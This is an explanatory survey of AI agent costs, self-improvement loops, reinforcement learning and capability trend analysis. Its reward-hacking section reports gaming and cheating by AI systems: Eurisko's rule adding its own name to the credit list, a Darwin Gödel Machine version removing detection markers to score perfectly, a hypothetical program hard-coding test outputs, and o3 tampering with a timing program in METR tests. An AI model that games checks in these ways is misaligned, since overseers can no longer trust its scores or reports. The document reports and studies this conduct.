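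Comparisons of cost are harder to interpret. On a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* for November 2026 lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a pass rate of 40% at a total cost of $1,575. In September, according to Android Developers, GPT-6 Astra passed 28% for $376. Sonnet cost about four times as much, but the margins of error overlap, and the two models scored almost the same on a measure that gives credit for partial solutions. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per success either. In *OpenRUA*, the cost per success ranged from $11 to $93 across three models, and the model with the cheapest tokens was not the cheapest per success.

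Agents can also use extra tokens on added modules that don't improve their results. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested agents on websites with and without modules that store lessons from earlier tasks. On the main benchmark, the agent without these modules had the highest average success rate with all three models and used the fewest tokens with two of them.

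### What keeps a long run productive

A long run makes progress if it brings in new information, has a working check on its results, and allows the agent to abandon an approach that has failed. If one of these is missing, an agent given a larger budget often repeats what it has already tried.

New information can restart a run that looks hopeless. In the original *Vending-Bench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread an email, noticed from the date that its goods had arrived after it first tried to stock the machine, tried again and made some sales.

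But an agent has to use the information it gets. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each to build cheap tools for large jobs. One agent opened a file of millions of items and saw only the first part, with a warning that the output was incomplete. It concluded that there were 49 items, handed in 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Of the 60 runs, 39 ended because the agent declared the task finished. Some of the runs that had hit the limit improved a lot when it was removed, but a larger budget would not have helped the agent that handed in 49 answers.

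Checking a model's answers helps most when the model can't judge its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers raised success by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each one was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. On TerminalBench, the final difference between having feedback and not was too small to be sure of, but models got most of their improvement within five submissions with it and needed up to 14 without it. Outside a benchmark, often nobody already knows the answer, so the larger gains carry over best to work that a program or proof checker can test.

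Telling a model that its answer is wrong doesn't ensure that it will find a better one. Even with this feedback, 99% of the unsolved runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Most of these runs still had tokens left.

Changing approach seems to be the hardest part for agents. The AI newsletter Turing Post describes a study from Tsinghua University and other institutions, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, in which agents had to improve other models by training them. The agents completed 5,111 training runs and raised the average benchmark score from 10.4% to 23%. But they usually chose a method at the start and made small adjustments to it, trying a different strategy in only about 2% of cases. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues asked to write research papers behaved in much the same way.

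The Tsinghua researchers tried to fix this. Adding memory and feedback raised scores further, but the agents did not change strategy more often. Giving them two to eight times as much inference compute helped on the easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest. Advice from people got the agents to start with a different method, but they went back to small adjustments once training began.

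## Whether a model can gain new ability from its own output

An agent keeps nothing it learned once its task ends, but a program that saves its results could build on them to make further gains. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote two such programs in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both made a series of discoveries and then mostly stopped.

AM, a program Lenat finished in 1976, searched for interesting mathematics. It started with about a hundred ideas from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for combining ideas, testing them on examples and judging which deserved more attention. From these it reached the counting numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, but after that its new ideas were mostly dull. Lenat's first explanation was that he had written the rules with sets in mind, so they gave poor guidance about numbers, and AM couldn't write new ones.

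In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown added another explanation. AM stored each idea as a short program in Lisp, a language that suits simple mathematics so well that a small random change to a short program often produces another meaningful idea. As the programs grew longer, random changes mostly produced nonsense. If so, AM's early success came partly from the choice of Lisp, which stopped helping as the programs grew longer.

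Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its own rules. Each rule had a score that went up when the rule helped make a valuable discovery. One new rule soon reached almost the maximum score. Lenat found that it searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put part of the program where Eurisko couldn't alter it.

Eurisko did better when an external test determined what worked. Lenat had it design fleets for a science-fiction war game and test them in simulated battles, where a rule couldn't get credit just by adding its name to a list. The fleets won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat regularly reviewed the results and threw out bad ideas, and he gave Eurisko only about 40% of the credit. In 1984 he began writing down by hand the common-sense knowledge he had come to think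 such programs needed.

### Sharpening, and the gap between solving and checking

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model keeps getting better without people correcting it along the way, and each round builds on the last. The definition allows outside help, such as a proof checker or a second model, as long as the loop runs automatically. It therefore covers both models that learn only from themselves and models that get corrections from outside.

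In 2025, Audrey Huang and others proposed that a model can learn from its own output through what they called sharpening, in which training shifts probability toward good answers the model could already produce. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. If it trains on its most common answer, it will soon be right nearly every time, even without outside information about which answer is correct. On another question, the model may give one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer only 30% of the time. The same training then reduces its success rate from 30% to almost zero, and giving it more attempts no longer helps.

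A model can do better than this if it is better at checking answers than at finding them, as most people are with a sudoku. Suppose 40 of its 100 answers are right, and it recognises 40 of the 60 wrong ones as wrong but believes the other 20. If it discards the answers it recognises as wrong and trains on the remaining 60, of which 40 are right, its accuracy rises from 40% to about 67%. But the wrong answers it now gives are all of the kind it believes, so filtering again removes nothing. The model is no longer better at checking than at solving, and a third of its answers are still wrong. Further improvement requires better checking, either by the model itself or from an outside source.

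### What happens over repeated rounds

Many published loops give the model more help than that, because researchers already have the right answers and use them to filter the model's reasoning. In *EvoCoT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected problems that a model had failed in all eight of its attempts. They showed the model the right answer, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and kept the reasoning only if the model could follow it to that answer. They then used the reasoning they kept for reinforcement learning (RL), first showing the model the whole solution and then removing steps from the end until it had to solve the problem alone. The improved model wrote the reasoning for the next round. The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

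| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

The starting scores already include the gains from ordinary RL, which had raised R1-Qwen-1.5B from 54.2 to 63.6. The new method added 3.1 points in two rounds and lost 0.9 in the third. Changes this small can depend on a few problems. In the second round, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved three more of the 40 problems in one set and one more of the 30 in another, and those four problems account for 1.8 of the 2.4 points it gained. The plateau is more convincing because all three models reached it at the same point.

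According to Liu and colleagues, the loop stalls when a model can't explain an answer even after seeing it. In one problem, Jeanette can juggle 3 objects, learns to juggle 2 more each week, and can therefore juggle 13 after five weeks. Qwen2.5-7B made it 11. When it saw that the answer was 13, it insisted in one attempt that 11 was right, and in another it worked out 11 and then wrote 13 at the end. Neither attempt gave it anything useful to train on. (About a tenth of the problems that stayed unsolved had a wrong answer in the answer key, which no amount of training could fix.)

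Two older methods, STaR and ReST-EM, are simpler. In STaR, a model answers each question once and trains on its reasoning wherever the final answer was right. In ReST-EM, it answers each question several times and trains on all the right attempts. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, tried both on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Their smallest model began at 38.1% accuracy. Three rounds of STaR raised this to only 38.5%, while three rounds of ReST-EM raised it to 45.5%. When they extended training to five rounds, accuracy under both methods rose and then fell.

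They blame the supply of training examples, which are mostly easy because a model mostly gets easy questions right. Even one of their larger models, with 7 billion weights, found no right answer in ten attempts for more than 500 of the questions, so it could not learn from them. Their method goes back to failed attempts, cuts each one off at the point where the model had already reached the right answer, and has the model answer from there. With this method added, the model kept improving through all five rounds, though by less each time. The method could rescue at least one failed attempt on nearly 70% of the hardest questions. But MedQA has only four options per question, so a model that considers them one by one will sometimes name the right one by luck.

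The results also show that self-training can improve a model substantially before it stalls. Three rounds of ReST-EM on its own reasoning brought the small model almost to the 46.6% it reached when trained on about eight times as many examples from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

If nobody has an answer key, the model's most common answer can stand in for one. Training on these majority answers for one round does little harm. Across three models and two tests, Zhong and colleagues got an average score of 66.3% using ReST-EM with majority answers, compared with 67.2% with true answers and 62.5% before training. Training for many rounds can do more harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a method called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. One copy of the model writes questions and earns the most when the other copy's answers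 agree about half the time, since such questions are probably neither too easy nor too hard. The other copy earns a reward whenever an answer matches its own majority. They then tested the answering copy on 500 mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Round | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
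| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time earns full reward here, so training can make it more consistent but less accurate. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the answer key exactly, so a change in how the model writes its answers might explain part of the fall in accuracy. That change wouldn't explain why the variety of its solutions, right and wrong, also shrank by more than a third.

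Models lose variety in a similar way when each generation trains on text that the previous one wrote, which is known as model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a hundred concerns some rare topic, and each generation learns from only 100 sentences by the one before. The chance that none of them mentions the topic is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and once that happens no later generation can bring the topic back. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain much rarer facts. Ilia Shumailov and others demonstrated the effect in 2024, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* cites later work in which even a tiny share of model-written text stopped larger training sets from helping. Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found, also in 2024, that models avoid collapse if the new text is added to the original data instead of replacing it. Zhong and colleagues kept their original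 examples in every round of STaR and ReST-EM for this reason, but accuracy eventually fell anyway, so a loop can also get worse for reasons other than collapse.

Without any check, a loop can also run indefinitely while changing very little. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and decided whether to keep it and whether to stop. In one run, Stroganov instructed GPT-4o to create a better version of itself and let it continue for 101 versions. About 30% of the words were new each time, but version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". GPT-4o described the result as a significant improvement, but Stroganov saw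 no measurable change in behaviour.

GPT-4o stopped on its own in only one of its nine runs, while two Claude models did so in all of theirs. The Claude models also discarded about 70% of their drafts, while GPT-4o discarded less than 4%. But each model judged its own work, so an early stop shows only that the model found nothing left to fix.

### A test for when learning has stopped

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called learnable information gain, meant to detect when a loop has run out of new material, before its accuracy falls. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then use it to compute the average −log(probability) of the tokens in the next round's text. Predictable text scores low.

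gain = average surprise at the new round's text − average surprise at the previous round's text

The small model was trained only on the previous round's text. If that text scores 2.0 and the new text scores 2.5, the gain is 0.5. If the new text also scores 2.0, the loop is producing more of what it produced before. Wang and colleagues stop training once the gain is below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. If the first gain is 0.5, they stop after two consecutive rounds with gains below 0.05.

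In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping by this rule raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below the result of picking the best round in hindsight. The rule needs no answer key and adds about 2% to the compute.

But new text isn't necessarily useful. A page of random letters would be extremely hard for the small model to predict, but it contains nothing useful to learn. A gain of zero also doesn't necessarily mean that the model's output has stopped changing. In theory, the gain is the distance between the old and new distributions of text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative) plus the change in the text's variety (its entropy, which can fall). If the distance is 0.3 and the variety falls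 by 0.3, the gain is zero even though the output is changing fast.

A loop with an answer key might also keep learning from familiar material, as a student can from more exercises of the same type. So the measure is best suited to loops that learn only from their own output. Wang and colleagues found that such a loop could start improving again when given outside data. Adding problems that resembled the model's mistakes raised its average mathematics score by another 2.1 points. Choosing problems only because they were new worked less well.

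### Loops that keep improving

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and given only the rules. For each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then uses the rules to search through hundreds of possible continuations, and it usually picks a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusts the network to suggest that better move straight away and to predict the winner more accurately. The next search starts from this stronger network and finds still better moves. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

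AlphaZero always had corrections to learn from, because searching ahead kept finding better moves than the network did alone, and the rules determined the result of every game without error. Playing those games took thousands of Google's AI chips, but the training loop turned that computation into better play. Few other activities have rules that both generate endless new problems and determine every result. Mathematics comes close, since a proof checker can verify any formal proof, but it can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

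Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies a similar idea to programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, a computer runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting points for more changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports two of AlphaEvolve's successes. One is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The other made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is AI speeding up its own development. But the calculation is a small part of training, and DeepMind put the overall saving in training time at 1%. Larger savings would require improvements to other calculations.

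*Recursive Self-Improvement* also describes about 700 experiments on nanochat, a small program for training language models. About 20 of them produced improvements that carried over to a larger model. An agent can still make progress at this low success rate when each experiment takes little compute and the program's error shows immediately whether a change helped.

Other agents rewrite their own scaffolding (also called a harness), the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, tests its changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, so it can return to one that looked unpromising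 at first. Over 80 rounds, it raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, from 20% to 50%, while the underlying model stayed the same.

AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* describes a more recent system that started from a higher score, improving from 69.7% to 77.0% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 in ten rounds without any change to the model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the paper on that system, changes to tools, memory and the software connecting them each improved results on their own, while changing only the system prompt made results worse. GPT-4o's 101 versions changed only the prompt. The finished scaffolding also helped models from three other families, so its benefit wasn't limited to the model it was developed with.

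Such gains compound only if a better model is also better at improving its scaffolding. AlphaSignal cites a paper that compared how well models of different strength did this and found a difference of at most 3.1 points. If that holds more widely, a stronger model will use good scaffolding well but won't design much better scaffolding for its successor than a weaker model would.

The newsletter AI Weekly reported on an agent that found only one improvement to its scaffolding. The report traces back to a Reddit post by Megadragon9, *What 1000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, which makes a narrower claim. After a couple of weeks of experiments with Terminal-Bench tasks, Megadragon9 concluded that an agent can propose a meaningful one-time change, but that continuous improvement depends mostly on running experiments well enough to know which changes can safely build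 on each other. The post isn't meant as a benchmark result, and one person's project can't establish that agents are limited to one improvement. Ten rounds of gains on the same kind of task are evidence against such a limit.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

RL on problems with known answers checks a model's output against something outside the model, but researchers disagree about what this training does. Some think it is a form of sharpening, which makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Others think it can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

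Researchers test whether RL adds new ability by giving the original model and the trained one many attempts at each problem and comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose the original model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 problems and no chance on the other 20. After RL, it has a 70% chance on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 8% to 42%. With a hundred attempts, it falls from 80% to 60%. RL has made the model much more useful, but the model can now solve fewer of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

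In 2025, Yang Yue and others reported that the models they trained with RL did better than the originals on a single attempt, but worse when both had many attempts. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, one original model solved every problem its RL-trained version did, plus four that the trained version never solved. Liu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that RL mainly makes a model's existing successful paths more likely.

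Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia got a different result the same year, after training a small model for far longer and on a wider range of problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest, but in some areas of mathematics the many-attempt score still fell. Yiyou Sun and others studied types of programming problem that a model never solved in 128 attempts. RL made almost no progress for a long time, and then the success rate rose quickly to nearly 100%. The researchers first had to give partial credit for passing some of the tests to get learning started.

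In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue offered a way to reconcile these results. They used artificial problems so that they knew exactly what their models had seen before. RL raised pass@128 only on problems slightly beyond what the model could already do. On easier problems it just made the model more reliable, and on much harder ones it had nothing to reward. If they are right, experiments that train on familiar problems will show sharpening, while those that train on well-chosen harder problems can show new ability.

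The 2026 results of Wang and colleagues don't fit the sharpening account neatly. In the first rounds of R-Zero, success in one attempt and success in eight rose together, and later both fell. Pure sharpening would raise success in one attempt and lower success in eight. But the early rise was under two points, and eight attempts are too few to find the limits of what a model can do. The same problem affects *EvoCoT*, which bases its claim on problems that a model had failed eight times. A model with a 5% chance on a problem fails eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, so some of these problems were probably within its reach from the start.

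When a model gets a very large number of attempts, it may reach a correct answer without sound reasoning. Answers in the contest that Yue and others used are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random a thousand times has a 63% chance of hitting the right one, and models guess better than that.

The difference between reliability and new ability also matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task has 40 steps, and a model succeeds at each step half the time. It will complete the task about once in a trillion attempts. If RL raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the task 13% of the time. The model could already do each step, but in practice it couldn't complete the task before RL.

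RL can probably add ability, given problems of the right difficulty and a good way to check answers, though much of what it usually adds is reliability. The evidence comes from small open models. Outsiders can't compare the leading systems before and after RL, because their makers don't release the pre-RL versions.

### When the score rises and the ability doesn't

A model can also earn its reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Suppose a programming task rewards any program that passes three tests. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. One attempt in a hundred instead checks for the three test inputs and prints the expected outputs, so it always passes. Because this trick succeeds five times as often, it makes up about 5% of the rewarded attempts. If each round of attempts matches the mix rewarded in the round before, the trick spreads quickly.

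| Round | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% |

The score has more than quadrupled, but the model is no better at programming, and it even makes fewer genuine attempts that it could learn from.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers wanted it to stop inventing the results of tools it hadn't run, and they used special markers in its output to detect invented results. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, much as Eurisko's rule had raised its own worth by editing the list of discoverers. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that timed its work. METR tested a finished model, so the results show that o3 still cheated after training, but not how much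 cheating had raised its scores during training.

A score can mislead even when the model doesn't cheat. Zhong and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a method that contrasts the model's right and wrong answers. Over three rounds, its GSM8K score rose from 91.4% to 91.9%, but its score on the medical questions, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 52.6% to 41.3%. Someone watching only the mathematics score would have thought the loop had levelled off and missed that the model was getting worse at other things.

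Developers can catch some of this with tests that training never uses. A program that prints three memorised outputs fails on a fourth input. But if developers keep choosing the version that does best on the hidden tests, the loop gradually fits those tests too.

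## Whether a bend or jump in the charts is real

A line on a chart of AI progress can turn upward because models have started to improve faster, or because of how a test is scored, which models are included, or where someone decided a new trend began. Researchers first argued about this when scores jumped suddenly on single tests.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and his coauthors collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights. Wei and his coauthors called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, and they argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models'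 results.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or nothing. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the improvement became smooth.

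A long task has the same effect as all-or-nothing scoring. If a task needs 50 correct steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p^50. The table shows four hypothetical models, each 3 percentage points more accurate per step than the last.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 50, on average | Chance of completing the task |
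|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 93% | 46.5 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 96% | 48 | 13% |
| 4 | 99% | 49.5 | 60% |

The number of correct steps rises in a straight line, while the chance of completing the task stays low and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more abrupt. On a test of 100 such tasks, Model 1 would have about a 60% chance of scoring zero.

Whether the leap matters depends on what a partly correct result is worth. A proof with one wrong step proves nothing, so for someone who needs proofs, Model 4 is useful and Model 1 isn't. If a person checks and repairs every step, Model 1 leaves five mistakes per task and Model 4 leaves one every two tasks, so the repair work shrinks steadily from Model 1 to Model 4. The leap is misleading only if it is taken as evidence that the models' underlying skill suddenly improved. A forecaster who had measured accuracy per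 step could have predicted it.

Later experiments suggest that scoring doesn't explain every jump, and that some real jumps can be predicted. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and others compared models by their error in predicting text instead of by their size. On several tests, models stayed at chance level until that error fell below a certain value and then began to improve, even when the scoring was continuous. The same year, Charlie Snell and others found that briefly training small models on a task made the jump appear at a smaller model size than it otherwise would. In some cases they could use the size of this shift to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

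The 50-step example also shows how a time horizon could grow exponentially. At 90% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 6.6 steps. At 95% this rises to 13.5 steps, and at 97.5% to 27, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can do. But if models failed only through random slips at a constant rate, their 80% horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, puts Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 1 hour and its 50% horizon at 14 hours. That gap is far too wide for random slips alone, and fits better with a model that does some tasks reliably and can't do others of the same length.

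Models can also correct their mistakes. A model that is 90% accurate but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors completes the 50-step task as often as one that is 99% accurate. Todd reports that many people expect time horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its work through a task of several weeks should manage one of several months. A reader of his post objected that junior programmers who learn to finish tasks lasting weeks aren't automatically ready to direct a project lasting years. If the reader is right, longer tasks need new skills as well as fewer mistakes, and there is less reason to expect the trend to bend upward.

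### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of capability to test whether the overall pace of progress had changed. The measures were its own index, the ECI; the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon; a measure it built from several mathematics benchmarks; and another it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace of progress |
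|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once at a date the program chooses |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
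| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a definite date |

A flexible curve nearly always fits the past better than a straight line, even when the pace hasn't changed. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it began with the models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve to them and compared its predictions with the scores of later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. If a curve predicts 140 and 143 and the actual scores are 142 and 147, it misses by 2 and 4. Epoch AI measured error by the root mean square of the misses, which gives extra weight to large ones. In this example it is √((2² + 4²)/2), or about 3.2. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rely mainly on forecasts for the following six months.

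The choice of models can also create a bend. If companies start releasing models more often, a chart with one point per release can seem to show faster progress. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with only the record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases, and with two versions that filled in the best score for every day, and reached the same main conclusions each time.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

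However, several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The curves are similar over the past data but diverge after it. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace in 2024 with steady progress since, while the hyperbola describes progress that accelerates without limit. Evidence for the bend in 2024 therefore doesn't show that the pace is still rising.

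Hindsight also affects the choice of curves, even when forecasts are tested on later data. Nobody would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI adds that "reasoning" is shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other: companies used more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The date when the pace changed isn't enough to tell which of these caused it.

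WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't prepared models for such conditions, which would explain why progress on this benchmark didn't speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a bend. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted, so Epoch AI doesn't assume that progress in other areas has sped up as much.

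### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Until then, the company's models had followed a straight line on the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which it calculates from internal and public benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads about 153 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart. That 8-point gain took two months and would normally have taken about six months.

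Anthropic published more than one estimate of how much the trend had steepened. If the new trend began with Opus 4.5, in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, in February, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

One unusual score can produce such different answers. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above that trend. The slope of the new trend depends on the start date chosen for it.

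| Start of the new trend | Expected gain since then | Actual gain | New slope | Compared with the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months earlier | 2.5 points | 7.5 points | 45 a year | 3 times |
| 4 months earlier | 5 points | 10 points | 30 a year | 2 times |
| 12 months earlier | 15 points | 20 points | 20 a year | 1.3 times |

A jump followed by the old pace describes this company better than any of the three slopes, but one model isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a new trend. The figure of 4.28 depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. It would mean a gain of about 11 points in two months instead of 8, and the article suggests that the chart may have been misread.

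Extending such a trend multiplies the uncertainty. *Over Eight Months* converted the jump into a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, while Todd estimated about 40. METR's longest task at the time took a person 30 hours, so its tests couldn't show which estimate was closer.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models available at the time hadn't helped significantly. But the company admitted that it could say little in public to support this, because the details of the research were sensitive. Todd also doubts that AI help caused the jump, because he estimates that earlier models sped up research too little to explain it.

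Another possible cause is a larger model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as some evidence that it was about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that its training took about 10^27 operations. *Over Eight Months* says this roughly fits the long-run trend in training compute for that date, though it may have been unusually high for Anthropic. A company that makes an unusually large increase in compute gets some of its future progress early and can't repeat the step as quickly. This explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, because the company's researchers may have found a way to make a larger model work.

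The jump may also be smaller on other benchmarks. Epoch AI's published scores up to August 2026 don't include Mythos Preview, but outsiders converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161. That is close to Epoch AI's trend value of 159.5 for that week and within its 90% interval of roughly 157 to 164. A reader of Todd's post noticed that the estimate isn't independent evidence, because it uses Anthropic's own data.

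The converted figure may be too high. Todd was told that Anthropic had given the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one that Epoch AI rates at 134. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, differences on its scale are about 27% larger than on Epoch AI's, and its 161 would correspond to 158.6 on Epoch AI's scale. But stretching a scale evenly makes the old and new slopes steeper by the same factor, so the mistake can't have caused the bend in Anthropic's own scores.

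Those scores compare Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic models, while Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any company. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below that trend when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below. A large jump in one company's scores can therefore be mostly that company catching up with its competitors.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was back on the company's old trend. If a research advance had helped models of every size equally, Opus 4.7 should have been above the trend too, unless its training was too far along to benefit. This somewhat supports the explanation based on size. It also means access to Mythos Preview hadn't yet sped up the next release, though nine days left little time for that.

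One release is weak evidence of a speedup or a slowdown, because Epoch AI's scores have a margin of error of about 2 points. Opus 4.6 gained 5.0 points over its predecessor, Opus 4.7 gained 1.0, Opus 4.8 gained 1.8 and Opus 5 gained 3.9, with only six to eleven weeks between releases. Looking at just one of these gains could make progress seem to have sped up sharply or nearly stopped.

Models released over seven more months helped to separate the jump from the trend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index, close to the lower of the two April ratios and far below 4.28. METR argued that a jump alone couldn't explain the scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview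 followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. The old slope was 15.5 points a year, so the new one would be about 25, compared with about 29 on METR's trend. In both versions, Anthropic's models improve much faster after the jump than they did before it.

OpenAI's models show a similar bend on a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks, their error in predicting text. An analysis METR published on 24 November shows this error falling faster from around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks delayed human work can explain most of this. In this explanation, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its initial training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused compute. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If it is right, the improvement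 is real, but the fast pace should end once OpenAI has caught up.

### The trend in late 2026

By September 2026, enough new models had come out for Epoch AI to update its estimate. Its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records and extended it to the end of the year.

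The chart could have looked like a plateau over the summer. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model on Epoch AI's list beat it by mid-August, when the trend had reached 164.5. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November, according to Stewart. The trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 was just above the interval and about five months ahead of the trend.

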